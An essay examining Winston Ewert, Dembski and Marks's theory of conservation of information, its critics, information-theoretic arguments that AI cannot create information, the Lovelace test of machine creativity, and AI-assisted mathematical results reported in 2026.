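# Winston Ewert and the argument that AI cannot create information

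## Ewert's work and the theory of conservation of information

Winston Ewert is a software engineer and a researcher in the intelligent-design movement. With the engineer Robert Marks and the mathematician William Dembski, he developed a theory they call conservation of information. According to the theory, a search does better than blind chance only by using information from outside itself, and obtaining that information takes at least as much information as the search gains from it. The three use the theory mainly to argue against Darwinian evolution, but they also apply it to computers, concluding that programs, including learning systems, produce nothing beyond what people put into them. Ewert later argued separately, from a classical limit on what programs can decide, that no AI will match its human makers.

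Ewert studied computer science at Trinity Western University and then went to Baylor University, where Marks works, for a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. He worked at Google as a software engineer for two years. According to Academic Influence's short biography, *Winston Ewert*, he then returned to Vancouver to work independently and with Erik J. Larson on a startup with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Discovery Institute, the Seattle think tank at the center of the intelligent-design movement, lists him on its own *Winston Ewert* page as a senior fellow of its Center for Science and Culture and its Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. His name usually comes after the better-known Dembski's, but an editor's note to Ewert's *Information, Past and Present* (2013) quotes Marks calling him "the brains behind many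 of our recent publications".

Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things are the work of a purposeful intelligence and that undirected natural processes could not have produced them. Biologists overwhelmingly reject it, and many class it as creationism. Critics usually object that it cannot be falsified and that badly designed organs refute it. In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (2007), the philosopher Elliott Sober, himself a critic, found problems with both objections and looked for a better account of testability. Critics mostly accept the mathematics of conservation of information, however, and a deck of cards is enough to check its main points.

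### From learning bias to no free lunch

The idea is older than its use against Darwin, and much of its early history is in machine learning. The phrase "conservation of information" goes back at least to the biologist Peter Medawar. Dembski recounts in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views) that Medawar used it in the 1980s for the fact that deduction from axioms only brings out what the axioms already contain. Marks, Dembski and Ewert (2017), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*, begin the mathematical history with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who asked in 1980 what a program needs in order to learn from examples.

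Suppose a program must sort ten objects into two classes and has been given the correct class for eight of them. All four ways of labeling the other two fit the eight examples perfectly, so the examples give no reason to prefer one. To get any further, the program needs what Mitchell called a bias, a basis other than fit to the data for choosing one generalization over another.

Cullen Schaffer turned this into a conservation law in 1994. Whatever the program guesses about the two unseen objects, it gets an average of one right across the four labelings. So a learner that does well on some problems does correspondingly badly on others. Schaffer compared a learner that beats chance everywhere, with no prior knowledge, to a perpetual motion machine. At one of his talks, about half the audience told him the result was obvious, and the other half insisted it was false.

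David Wolpert and William Macready proved the matching result for search in 1997 and named it the no free lunch theorem. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician and critic of intelligent design, gives a clear account of it in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2006). In his setting, a function f gives each candidate in a finite set V a score from a finite set S. There are |S|^|V| such functions, so a hundred candidates with scores of 0 or 1 give 2^100 functions. An algorithm examines candidates one at a time, without repeats, and may use everything it has seen to choose the next. The theorem is that, averaged over all the functions, every algorithm has the same chance of finding a good candidate among the first k it examines.

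The proof takes a few lines. Choosing one function at random, with equal chances for all, amounts to rolling a fair die separately for each candidate's score. The scores an algorithm has seen are therefore no guide to the rest. Every algorithm sees a sequence of scores with the same statistical distribution, so no rule for picking the next candidate can help. Häggström notes that the proof only needs the scores to be well shuffled among the candidates, which is a weaker condition than fair dice. He thinks a deck of cards captures nearly all there is to the theorem. If someone spreads a shuffled deck face down and looks for the ace of spades, no order of turning the cards over is better than any other.

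### Measuring help in bits

Marks, Dembski and Ewert use the same deck. With five flips allowed, the chance of finding the ace is p = 5/52, or about 9.6%, however cleverly the searcher chooses. They express the difficulty of a search in bits and call it the endogenous information:

I = −log₂ p

For the ace, I = log₂(52/5) = 3.38 bits, which makes finding it a little harder than correctly guessing three coin tosses in a row. Finding a particular 28-character phrase by typing at random from 26 letters and a space comes to 133 bits.

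Now suppose that the dealer lays the shuffled deck out in four rows of thirteen, and that an onlooker who has seen the faces points to the row with the ace in it. Five flips within that row succeed with probability q = 5/13, about 38%. The active information is the number of bits by which the assisted search improves on the blind one:

I₊ = log₂(q/p)

Here q/p is exactly 4, so the tip was worth 2 bits, and 1.38 bits of difficulty remain. A search that does only as well as chance has zero active information. A false tip makes it negative. If the onlooker points to the wrong row and the searcher trusts him, q is 0 and the active information is minus infinity.

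If there is no onlooker and the searcher picks a row at random, it contains the ace one time in four. The chance of success is then 1/4 × 5/13 = 5/52, the same as when the searcher chooses from all 52 cards. Restricting the search to one row helps only someone who already knows something about where the ace is.

The word "information" can mislead. Active information compares two success rates, and it is positive whenever a search does better than chance, for whatever reason. A knowledgeable onlooker produces it, and so would a draft of air that happened to turn the ace over. The number alone doesn't show whether a mind supplied the help, so inferring a designer from active information requires a further argument.

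### The search for a search

That further argument concerns where the assistance in an assisted search comes from. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) grant that an assisted search can succeed where a blind one has no realistic chance. They argue that someone or something had to choose this search from all those available, and that the choice itself looks like a search. Dembski names the paper as one of three central ones, along with one he and Marks published in 2009 and a more general treatment from 2013, co-written with Ewert.

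The basic theorem concerns a collection of possible searches for the same target. If a search drawn at random from the collection succeeds, on average, with probability p, the blind rate, then the chance of drawing a search that succeeds with probability q or more is at most p/q.

To see why, let r be the share of searches in the collection that are that good. Each of them succeeds with probability at least q, so together they contribute at least r × q to the average. The other searches contribute at least zero. Since the average is p, r × q is at most p, and r is at most p/q. (This is Markov's inequality.) In bits, the difficulty of finding a good search is −log₂ r, which is at least log₂(q/p), the active information. In the card game, the good search is "use the right row". A blind choice finds it one time in four, and p/q is also one in four, so the difficulty and the active information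 are both 2 bits.

*Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* gives an example with sixteen squares and a target in the bottom right corner. One search picks a square at random from all sixteen and succeeds one time in 16, another picks from the right half and succeeds one time in 8, and a third picks from the top half and never succeeds. The three rates average to 1/16, so choosing one of these searches at random gives no gain over blind search, as the theory of conservation of information requires. Marks, Dembski and Ewert make an arithmetic error and give the average as 1/12, which would be a gain of 0.415 bits.

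The book also proves a stricter version, in which a "search" is any probability distribution over N possible outcomes and all such distributions are equally likely. The chance of drawing one that gives the target a probability of at least q is (1 − q)^(N−1). When N is large and q is small, the information needed to find such a search is about q/p in natural-log units, whereas the basic theorem gives only the logarithm of that ratio. For example, with a million outcomes, raising the target's probability from one in a million (p) to one in a thousand (q) corresponds to about 10 bits of active information, but finding a search that does this takes about 1,440 bits. On this basis, the book claims that finding a good search is exponentially harder than the search it is meant to help.

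Dembski still defends the theory in much the same form, most recently in a monograph for the journal *BIO-Complexity* that he presents in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*. In *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), an episode of the Discovery Institute's podcast ID the Future, he explained it with the example of searching for an Easter egg in a huge field. A friend who knows where the egg is can direct the seeker to it through an earpiece. But the friend could have given many other directions, and the right ones are as hard to find as the egg. If the friend has a map, someone had to put the X in the right place. Each explanation of the success moves the improbability back a step. In the episode, Dembski also distinguished his law from the no free lunch theorems, which he regards as related.

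The theorem depends almost entirely on the premise that the searches in the collection succeed, on average, as often as blind search. The book states this premise explicitly in the middle of the proof and adds in a footnote that a small selection of searches need not satisfy it. The searches recommended by an honest onlooker violate it, because each succeeds 5 times in 13. The theorem therefore applies to someone who draws searches from a pool with no bias toward the target. The proof cannot settle whether nature drew from such a pool.

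### Should every problem count equally?

Häggström criticized an earlier form of the argument, in which Dembski applied Wolpert and Macready's theorem directly to evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. Wolpert criticized this use of the theorem in a review titled "William Dembski's treatment of the no free lunch theorems is written in jello". The search is over DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, about three billion base pairs, and each sequence's score is the fitness of the resulting organism. Häggström agrees that blind search through such a space is hopeless. Evolution is a local search that moves by small mutations from a sequence to its neighbors and keeps the improvements. According to the theorem, it should do no better than blind search if every possible assignment of fitness to sequences counts equally.

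He then describes a world with equally weighted assignments. The fitness of each sequence would be random and independent of the others, so a sequence one letter away from a healthy genome would be no more likely to work than a random string. People carry new mutations all the time, and if fitness behaved like that, Häggström observes, none of us would be alive. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. This clustering is largely what makes local search work, because a change that improves fitness probably leads toward sequences that are fitter still.

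The card example shows how much a little clustering can help a search. Suppose the dealer sorts the deck by suit, one suit to a row, shuffles the cards within each row and tells nobody which row is which. The searcher turns over a card, stays in that row if it is a spade, and otherwise moves to the next row. The spades are equally likely to be in the first, second, third or fourth row the searcher tries, which leaves five, four, three or two flips among the spades, respectively. The chance of finding the ace is therefore 14/52, or 27%, almost three times the chance in a blind search. The searcher gains 1.5 bits of active information without an onlooker pointing at anything.

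The search-for-a-search theorem appears to avoid Häggström's objection, since it averages over searches and keeps the fitness landscape fixed. Joe Felsenstein, a geneticist at the University of Washington, and Tom English answered that version in March 2015 on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology. Ewert replied that they had not disputed any of the theorems. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), Felsenstein agreed, and said that they disputed what follows from the theorems. The "searches" in the proof include processes that ignore fitness and processes that prefer the less fit. Those processes are ruled out once there are organisms that reproduce and whose genes affect how well they do so. The remaining ones do far better than blind search, even on a very rough landscape. Physics also makes the landscape smoother, because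 distant things interact weakly. Many genes therefore barely affect one another, and a small change in one of them usually has a small effect.

This seems right to me, though it establishes less than a reader might think. Felsenstein and English show that active information can arise from reproduction and ordinary physics without anyone intervening. Felsenstein leaves open whether that is enough to produce a bird, but he correctly points out that nothing in the theorems implies it isn't.

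Ewert answers that the regularities themselves need explaining. In the card game, for example, somebody sorted the deck. He argued in his reply that selection, replication and mutation are not sufficient without a suitable fitness landscape, and that explaining the landscape requires something beyond Darwinism, such as natural laws. He considers a process biased toward producing birds at least as improbable as the birds themselves. Ewert has planned a book on this theme called *Get Your Own Dirt*. The title is the punchline of an old joke, in which God is replying to a scientist who has offered to make a man out of dirt, as God did.

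The question is fair, and people outside the movement have asked it too. Häggström traces Dembski's use of the theorem to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who wondered about the origin of the landscapes that Darwinian evolution searches so well. An article in the journal *Zygon*, *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, draws on computer science to report that evolutionary algorithms work only under stringent preconditions and that their details also need careful tuning.

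But Ewert does more than ask the question. He calls a bird-making process improbable, which requires a probability for it, and so a weighting over all the ways the laws of nature might have been. With cards, shuffling provides the weighting, but nobody knows of a comparable process that produced the laws of physics. Häggström points out that uniform distributions have no special standing as descriptions of nature and only rarely fit. He attributes the clustering of fitness to the tendency, found throughout science, for similar causes to have similar effects. Felsenstein similarly says that the "laws" in Ewert's reply may simply be the laws of physics.

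The theorems don't help either side explain why physics is regular at all. Dembski ends his regress with an intelligence, and on ID the Future he allowed that knowledge, instead of another improbable event, can account for a raised probability. But the friend with the earpiece had to learn where the egg was, and by the same reasoning that knowledge would have to be accounted for too. To stop at a designer, Dembski has to assume that a mind can create information and that a physical process cannot, which is the point in dispute.

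## Do learning systems only rearrange what they are given?

Marks, Dembski and Ewert apply conservation of information to computers. They argue that a search beats chance only by using information from outside itself. In a program, they say, that information comes from the programmer or the data, so the program itself creates none. In *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* they quote the physicist Leon Brillouin, who wrote in 1956 that a computing machine "does not create any new information". Brillouin added that the machine performs a very valuable transformation of known information. Whether the argument limits AI depends on how valuable such a transformation can be.

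### Looking for the answer in the code

Ewert came to the subject by analyzing computer simulations of evolution. The simplest is the "weasel" program from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It starts with a random string of 28 characters, makes copies with random changes, keeps the copy closest to the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel", and repeats. It reaches the phrase in a few dozen generations, while random typing would take about 10^40 attempts. In ID the Future's interview *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), Ewert objected that Dawkins had programmed in the target phrase and defined fitness as similarity to it. He is right, and Dawkins had warned readers that evolution has no such distant target. Dawkins wanted to show only that step-by-step selection is far more powerful than random guessing.

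Marks, Dembski and Ewert treat the part of the program that knows the phrase as an oracle, which returns the number of wrong letters in each guess. They then compare ways of using this feedback. The best evolutionary search run they list took 3,523 guesses, while a method of Ewert's took 77. His method first submits strings of a single repeated letter to learn how often each letter occurs in the phrase, then works from left to right, trying the most common letters first. Each answer from the oracle is a number from 0 to 28 and so carries at most 4.9 bits, which means no method can reliably find a 133-bit phrase in fewer than 28 guesses. All the information about the phrase comes from the oracle, and the methods differ only in how efficiently they use it.

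The physicist Dave Thomas wrote a program to which this objection would not apply. He presented it on The Panda's Thumb (2006) as a genetic algorithm, a search by mutation, recombination and selection, that needs no details of the solution. The program works on the Steiner problem, which is to connect a set of points, such as towns, with the shortest network of straight roads, adding junctions between the towns where they shorten it. It penalizes each network for its length and adds a large penalty if any town is cut off. Thomas challenged his critics to point to the lines of code that secretly supply the answer.

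Ewert, Dembski and Marks responded in 2012 with *Climbing the Steiner Tree*. One version of the program, written in Fortran, gave every starting network at least two junctions and favored central locations for them. A later C++ version picked a random number of junctions, then immediately replaced it with the maximum, four, on a line that Thomas had marked "over-ride!!!". The paper's abstract, reprinted in Uncommon Descent's *Memo to physicist David Thomas* (2012), also lists a skewed selection rule that made selection more powerful and a structure that made lucky recombinations more likely. The three concluded that the program succeeds because a human programmer put the necessary information into it. Ewert now calls this kind of help "teleological fine tuning" and says he finds it very often.

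Thomas replied in *Target?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2016) that the rule about central locations was only in the Fortran version, and that he had dropped it as unnecessary from the much faster C++ version. That doesn't answer the objection to the "over-ride!!!" line, which is in the C++ version. But the number of junctions is a small part of a solution, and the program still had to find their positions. Thomas also accused his critics of substituting an easier problem, connecting the towns without extra junctions. In a five-town example, the shortest network without extra junctions has a length of 1,246, compared with 1,212 for the true solution. Ewert and his co-authors pointed out that random guessing soon finds the solution to the easier problem. They also described the program's near misses as longer than 1,246, although the two best were 1,217 and 1,224.

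A contest that Thomas held in August 2006 is more direct evidence of what the code contains. He published the whole program, including the fitness function, and invited readers to work out the shortest network for six points in a three-by-two rectangle. By his account, no supporter of intelligent design found it. One of them, Salvador Cordova, submitted a network that was short but not the shortest. Several other contestants did find the solution, some by reasoning and some by running their own genetic algorithms. The program's solution had surprised Thomas too. Unlike the weasel program, which has its answer written in the code, Thomas's program contains a way to recognize a good answer, which a person or a program still has to search for.

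Active information doesn't distinguish a good search method from a stored answer, since it counts both as outside help. In NMSR's *War of the Weasels*, Thomas makes a similar complaint about complex specified information, a related measure of Dembski's. A program that always solves its problem scores zero on that measure, so success can never count in its favor.

### What the designer supplies and what the data supply

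Learning programs take much of their information from examples. *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* illustrates this with a program that tells sumo wrestlers from professional basketball players. The training data are the heights and weights of 30 athletes of each kind, plotted on a chart. The program has to separate the two groups with a straight line that meets the left edge of the chart at weight A and the right edge at weight B. It searches for the values of A and B that classify the most athletes correctly. With A at 175 pounds and B at 330, it gets all 60 right. The designer can then throw the data away and use the line to classify new athletes.

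The designer also had to choose which side of the line stood for which sport. With the wrong choice, the best line the program can find gets only 35 right. For some problems no straight line works, as when each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square. Marks, Dembski and Ewert conclude that a learning program needs prior knowledge built in, as Mitchell argued in 1980.

The designer did choose what to measure, the type of rule and the standard of success, and somebody labeled the athletes. But the values 175 and 330 came from the athletes' bodies, and the designer need not have known them. The data could even have determined which side was which, since a program that tried both arrangements would have scored 60 with one and 35 with the other. The second step of the argument holds, because the information did come from the programmer or the data, but it doesn't follow that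 people put all of it in. An astronomer who works out a planet's orbit from observations also gets the information from outside, and still learns something.

People can also raise a program's score without adding any knowledge. Marks recalls early attempts to forecast financial markets with neural networks. The developers had set some data aside for testing, but they kept redesigning their networks until one did well on the test. By then they had in effect trained on the test data too. When they traded with the networks in real time, they lost money.

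Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, gave the need for prior assumptions a more general mathematical form, with some funding from the Bradley Center. They treat learning as a search for a target, such as the set of acceptable classification rules, guided by a dataset. They define an algorithm's bias toward a target as its average chance of success per guess, taken over the datasets it might receive, minus the chance p for a random guess:

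Bias = average success − p

One of their theorems is that an algorithm with zero bias does no better than random guessing, which follows directly from the definition of bias. Another is that an algorithm's biases toward all possible targets of a given size add up to zero. This is because its probabilities for the candidates must total one, so giving more to some leaves less for others.

They give an example in which a set of objects can be labeled in 2^100 ways, as with a hundred objects and two classes, and 2^10 of those labelings are good enough. If an algorithm has no bias toward the good labelings, the probability of drawing a dataset that gives it at least an even chance of success per guess is at most (2^10/2^100) ÷ ½, or 2^−89, so useful learning is practically impossible without bias.

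Some of that bias comes from the designer. Montañez and colleagues cite experiments by Ulyanov and others in which untrained image-processing networks restored damaged pictures, with results competitive with those of trained networks. Much of that performance evidently came from the networks' design. But datasets that reliably point toward the right answer also raise the average success, and therefore the bias as the theorems define it. Montañez and colleagues describe a positive dependence between targets and data as the basis of all successful machine learning. The theorems don't separate the designer's contribution from the world's, and they hold for any rule that turns evidence into guesses, whether a computer or a person applies it.

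In Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI*, Dembski contrasts Tesla's driving software, which learns from billions of video frames, with people, who learn to drive from far less. He takes this as a sign that human intelligence is fundamentally different and probably beyond the reach of machines. The difference in data is real, but on the theory's own terms, someone who learns from less data has better prior assumptions for the task, and those assumptions also need a source.

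### Entropy, program length and success

Other writers at the Bradley Center argue from standard information theory, where "information" has different meanings. Eric Holloway, a senior fellow there with a doctorate from Baylor, used Claude Shannon's measure, entropy, in his 2023 article *Can AI Create its Own Information?*. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process. A fair die roll has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A program that reports only whether the roll was odd or even outputs 1 bit. No calculation on the roll can yield more than 2.58 bits, because six possible inputs lead to at most six possible outputs.

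Holloway treats a training dataset D as the random quantity. Training is a function T applied to D, and generating new text or images is a further function G applied to the result. Since no function can increase entropy,

H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D)

Ewert concludes that AI can never gain more information than its original dataset contained, and that the singularity, the predicted takeover of human creativity by AI, will therefore never happen.

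The inequality is correct, but it covers only processes with no other input. Training usually starts from random settings, and a text generator usually draws random numbers to choose its words. Either can raise the entropy of the output above that of the data. A system that runs experiments or looks things up also takes in data that were not in D. But entropy is a poor measure of creativity, since a page of random typing has more of it than a page of *Hamlet*. Holloway's conclusion about the singularity depends on a link between entropy and ability, which he doesn't supply.

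Glauco Amigo, an engineer who also holds a Baylor doctorate, relied on Kolmogorov complexity in an October 2025 article for Mind Matters, *Natural Intelligence Creates Information; AI Processes It*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a low K, because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a high one, because there is no shorter way to produce them than to list them. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

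K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c

where the constant c depends on f but not on x. The output can always be described by giving the input and the program. Amigo grants that randomness can raise K, but he credits any novelty that results to the random source.

Even a machine that could prove any provable theorem in a second would satisfy this bound. If a mathematical statement has a proof, a simple program can find one by listing every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a valid proof of the statement from the axioms. It prints the first one that is. The program only has to contain the axioms, the rules for checking and the statement, so the proof's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than that of the axioms and the statement together, however long and ingenious the proof is. By this measure, Euclid's proofs added almost nothing to his axioms and the statements of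 his theorems.

Amigo writes that if an AI derived relativity or solved quantum gravity, that would be astonishing but would not show that the AI could choose for a purpose. His claim is therefore about agency and doesn't limit what AI can discover. His contrast between AI and people depends on free will. He holds that free choices create new algorithmic information, but concedes that if prior physical states determine human choices, people create none either. The mathematics can't show whether human choices are determined in this way.

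Nor could anyone confirm the contrast by examining what people write. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that for any given formal system, there is a limit such that nobody can prove within the system that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds it. The limit is often no more than a few thousand. A long novel's complexity may well be higher, but nobody could prove that within the system.

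Active information has no fixed relation to entropy or Kolmogorov complexity. A program that always wins at chess has a lot of active information, whether it calculates its moves or looks them up. It is the only one of the three measures that tracks ability, and nothing in its definition prevents a program from doing better than its author. The limits on the other two can't be applied to it just because all three are called information.

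### Learning chess from the rules

The hardest case for the argument is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level by repeatedly playing against itself and adjusting its neural network based on the results. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the trained network is large. AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing when its learning is measured by entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, but they reject that conclusion as clearly wrong.

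A defender of the argument would probably reply that people supplied the rules, the goal of winning and the method of learning. They did, and the method suited chess, because what a player learns from one position often helps in similar ones, unlike with cards in a shuffled deck. But the people who supplied all this could not play at AlphaZero's level. One could argue that the winning strategy was already in the rules, as a proof is already in its axioms. In that sense, though, a beginner who has just learned how the pieces move also has the whole of chess strategy, and will still lose to any decent player. If a system can improve from that beginner's level to AlphaZero's and still produce "nothing beyond what was put in", then the phrase does not limit how skilled a system can become.

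What separates the beginner from AlphaZero is computation, which entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both ignore. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes it into account. They consider an observer who can use only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of some data X, counting both the length of the program and the bits still needed to specify the data with its help:

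|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn from them. The second term is the part that still looks random to the observer.

By this measure, deterministic computation can add information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string's entropy is still only k, but to an observer who lacks the seed and has realistic limits on computing time, it looks like almost n bits of pure randomness, with almost no structure to learn. Computation can also produce structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and patterns emerge that travel and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply run the rules,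 but one with less power does better to learn the types of pattern and how they behave, and ends up with a longer program than the one that generated the data.

None of this refutes Holloway's or Amigo's inequality, since epiplexity is a different quantity. Some of the case for epiplexity is also still experimental. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks and measuring roughly how far and how slowly the prediction error falls. Their general proof that epiplexity can grow without limit depends on some functions being easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, and it guarantees only very slow growth. They also caution that a high value doesn't mean the structure will be useful for any particular task. But people have limited computing power too. They can know the axioms without knowing the proof, or have all of Thomas's code without knowing the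 shortest network, and for them the result of the computation is new information.

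## The Lovelace test and machine creativity

Even if a computation gives people new information, the machine may not have created anything. In the last chapter of *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*, Marks, Dembski and Ewert adopt a test of machine creativity named after Ada Lovelace, which they think computers cannot pass. Their example of what a machine would have to do is prove the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician and an AI did together in November 2026.

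### From Lovelace's remark to a test

Lovelace wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". But in another note she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations. She suggested using it on the motion of the Moon, where astronomers' published calculations disagreed.

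The quotation that Marks, Dembski and Ewert attribute to Ada Lovelace, that computers "merely do that which we order them, via programs, to do", is a later paraphrase. When she wrote in 1843, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Her remark was also about one machine, the Analytical Engine, while the paraphrase is about computers in general. The range of things people know how to order a machine to do can grow, and it now includes learning.

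Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made a test out of the remark with two colleagues. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, offered it as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its side of a typed conversation from a person's. They objected that the Turing test encourages programmers to trick the judges. In their own test, an artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if it meets three conditions:

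1. A produces an output o.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke but the result of processes that A can repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives a version in which the explanation in the third condition must appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. Marks, Dembski and Ewert omit that clause when they list the conditions in a footnote. Their main text, parts of which Marks had published as an article in 2014, has a looser version. They write that a machine demonstrates strong AI when its creator can't explain its creativity. By strong AI they mean a machine that has human intellectual abilities and doesn't just mimic them. Because this definition already includes creativity, someone has to decide that an output is creative before asking whether anyone can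 explain it.

Other wordings change the test again. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *Non-Computable You*, Marks asks whether the programmer, looking back, is unable to explain the result. *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI*, published by Mind Matters, requires output beyond the programmer's "explanation or intent". The "or" would let a repeatable software bug pass, because no programmer intends one. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) instead had a human evaluator judge what the machine makes. His version allows comparisons between systems and doesn't depend on what the designer fails to understand.

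### What counts as an explanation?

Marks, Dembski and Ewert connect the test to conservation of information and conclude from it that a program can't be creative beyond what its programmer put into it. They apply this argument to simulated evolution as well as AI. In their view, Avida and EV, two programs that simulate evolving organisms, work only because the programmers had a goal and built in help toward it, so these programs also fail the Lovelace test. They add that a program written to evolve antennas will never learn to play championship chess, because somebody would have to write a separate program with chess-playing goals. This example is dated because a single language model can now write stories, code and proofs, although its developers did train it on all of these.

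They don't count surprise as creativity. Ewert and Marks had worked with colleagues on evolving the behavior of swarms, and some of the results surprised them, but they could explain these afterwards by examining their own program. This exclusion is reasonable. They exclude neural networks on different grounds. They write that such networks have no built-in means of explaining themselves but "behave in the manner the programmer intended". That changes the question from whether the designer can explain an output to whether the designer wanted it. A designer can get a wanted output without being able to explain it, as when a horse breeder tries to produce a faster foal and gets one without knowing what makes it fast.

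In Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI*, the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras pointed out a related problem to Marks. If a designer sets out to build a creative machine and succeeds, the success doesn't surprise the designer, so the machine would fail a test that requires the designer to be surprised.

The difficulty of the original test depends on how much an explanation has to include. Designers can in principle record every operation a program performs. If that record counts as an explanation, no program can ever pass, so failing is not evidence about a program's creativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long, complex program printed, say, 3.16 and not 3.17, so a great many programs pass if the explanation must be complete. But anyone can give a schematic explanation, that the computer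 took the input, processed it and produced an answer, and no program passes if that is enough.

The designers of a large language model know its architecture and how they trained it, and they can log every multiplication. Researchers can also trace some of a model's behavior to particular parts of its network. But nobody can yet work out from the network why a long stretch of a model's reasoning arrived at one idea and not another. In the ordinary sense of "explain", large models therefore already meet the third condition for much of what they write, and the condition is a poor measure of creativity because even a dull limerick can meet it.

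The test is no easier to apply to people. Marks, Dembski and Ewert write only that humans "appear to pass" in mathematics and music. They could hardly claim more, because the third condition requires a designer who can't explain the output. People have no designer if unguided evolution produced them, and if an intelligent designer did, as the three believe, that designer may understand how people think. Ewert has also argued elsewhere that human reasoning is algorithmic, which would put people in the same position as computers.

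Their evidence for human creativity is that people can't explain their own best ideas. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that a solution had come to him like lightning and that he couldn't say what had led him to it. Paul McCartney spent about a month asking people in the music business whether they had heard the melody of "Yesterday", because he was worried he hadn't written it. But McCartney was not his own designer, and a program wouldn't pass the Lovelace test merely because it couldn't explain its own output. The three also find the test in American patent law. In 1941 the Supreme Court required an invention to show a "flash of creative genius", a standard that Congress rejected in 1952.

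### The Riemann hypothesis and the dominoes

Strong AI, according to the book, must create beyond the level that its "foundational axioms" allow. The two examples are writing a great novel and proving the Riemann hypothesis without the machine's creator "setting up all the dominoes to knock down". Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

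ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to the complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers stay about as close to their average distribution as they could.

The remark about axioms is hard to reconcile with this example, because any proof of the hypothesis derives from axioms, whoever finds it. The condition about dominoes is more useful because it concerns how much of the work the machine's makers did.

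On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows logically.

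The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, describes further computer checks that confirmed the proof, a 76,000-line version from November 25, and an extension of the result to a family of related functions. The checks established that the hypothesis is true, but they give no evidence about who had the ideas.

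The proof arguably doesn't meet the book's condition. Alpöge works for the company that made the machine, and he guided the approach. Most approaches to a famous problem lead nowhere, so picking a good one may be the most valuable part of the work. In the card game used to illustrate active information, picking a good approach would be like pointing to the row with the ace in it. Claude had also learned from a large body of human-written mathematics.

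But the condition is only that the creator must not set up all the dominoes. If Alpöge had set them all up, he would have had a proof, and nobody had found one in 167 years. He also says Claude was well ahead of him near the end, when the approach had to be turned into a complete argument. And if training data count as dominoes, human mathematicians can't meet the condition either, since they too learn from their predecessors. Taken literally, the condition is met. Alpöge's remark is too brief to settle the separate question of how much credit Claude deserves for the main ideas.

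The three conditions from 2001 don't fit a collaboration well. Claude could repeat its computations if someone restored the same settings and random draws, but it couldn't repeat Alpöge's guidance, which was also part of the process.

People seem to have played a smaller part in two other results of 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Erdős had expected the opposite answer, so the model was not just completing an argument he had laid out.

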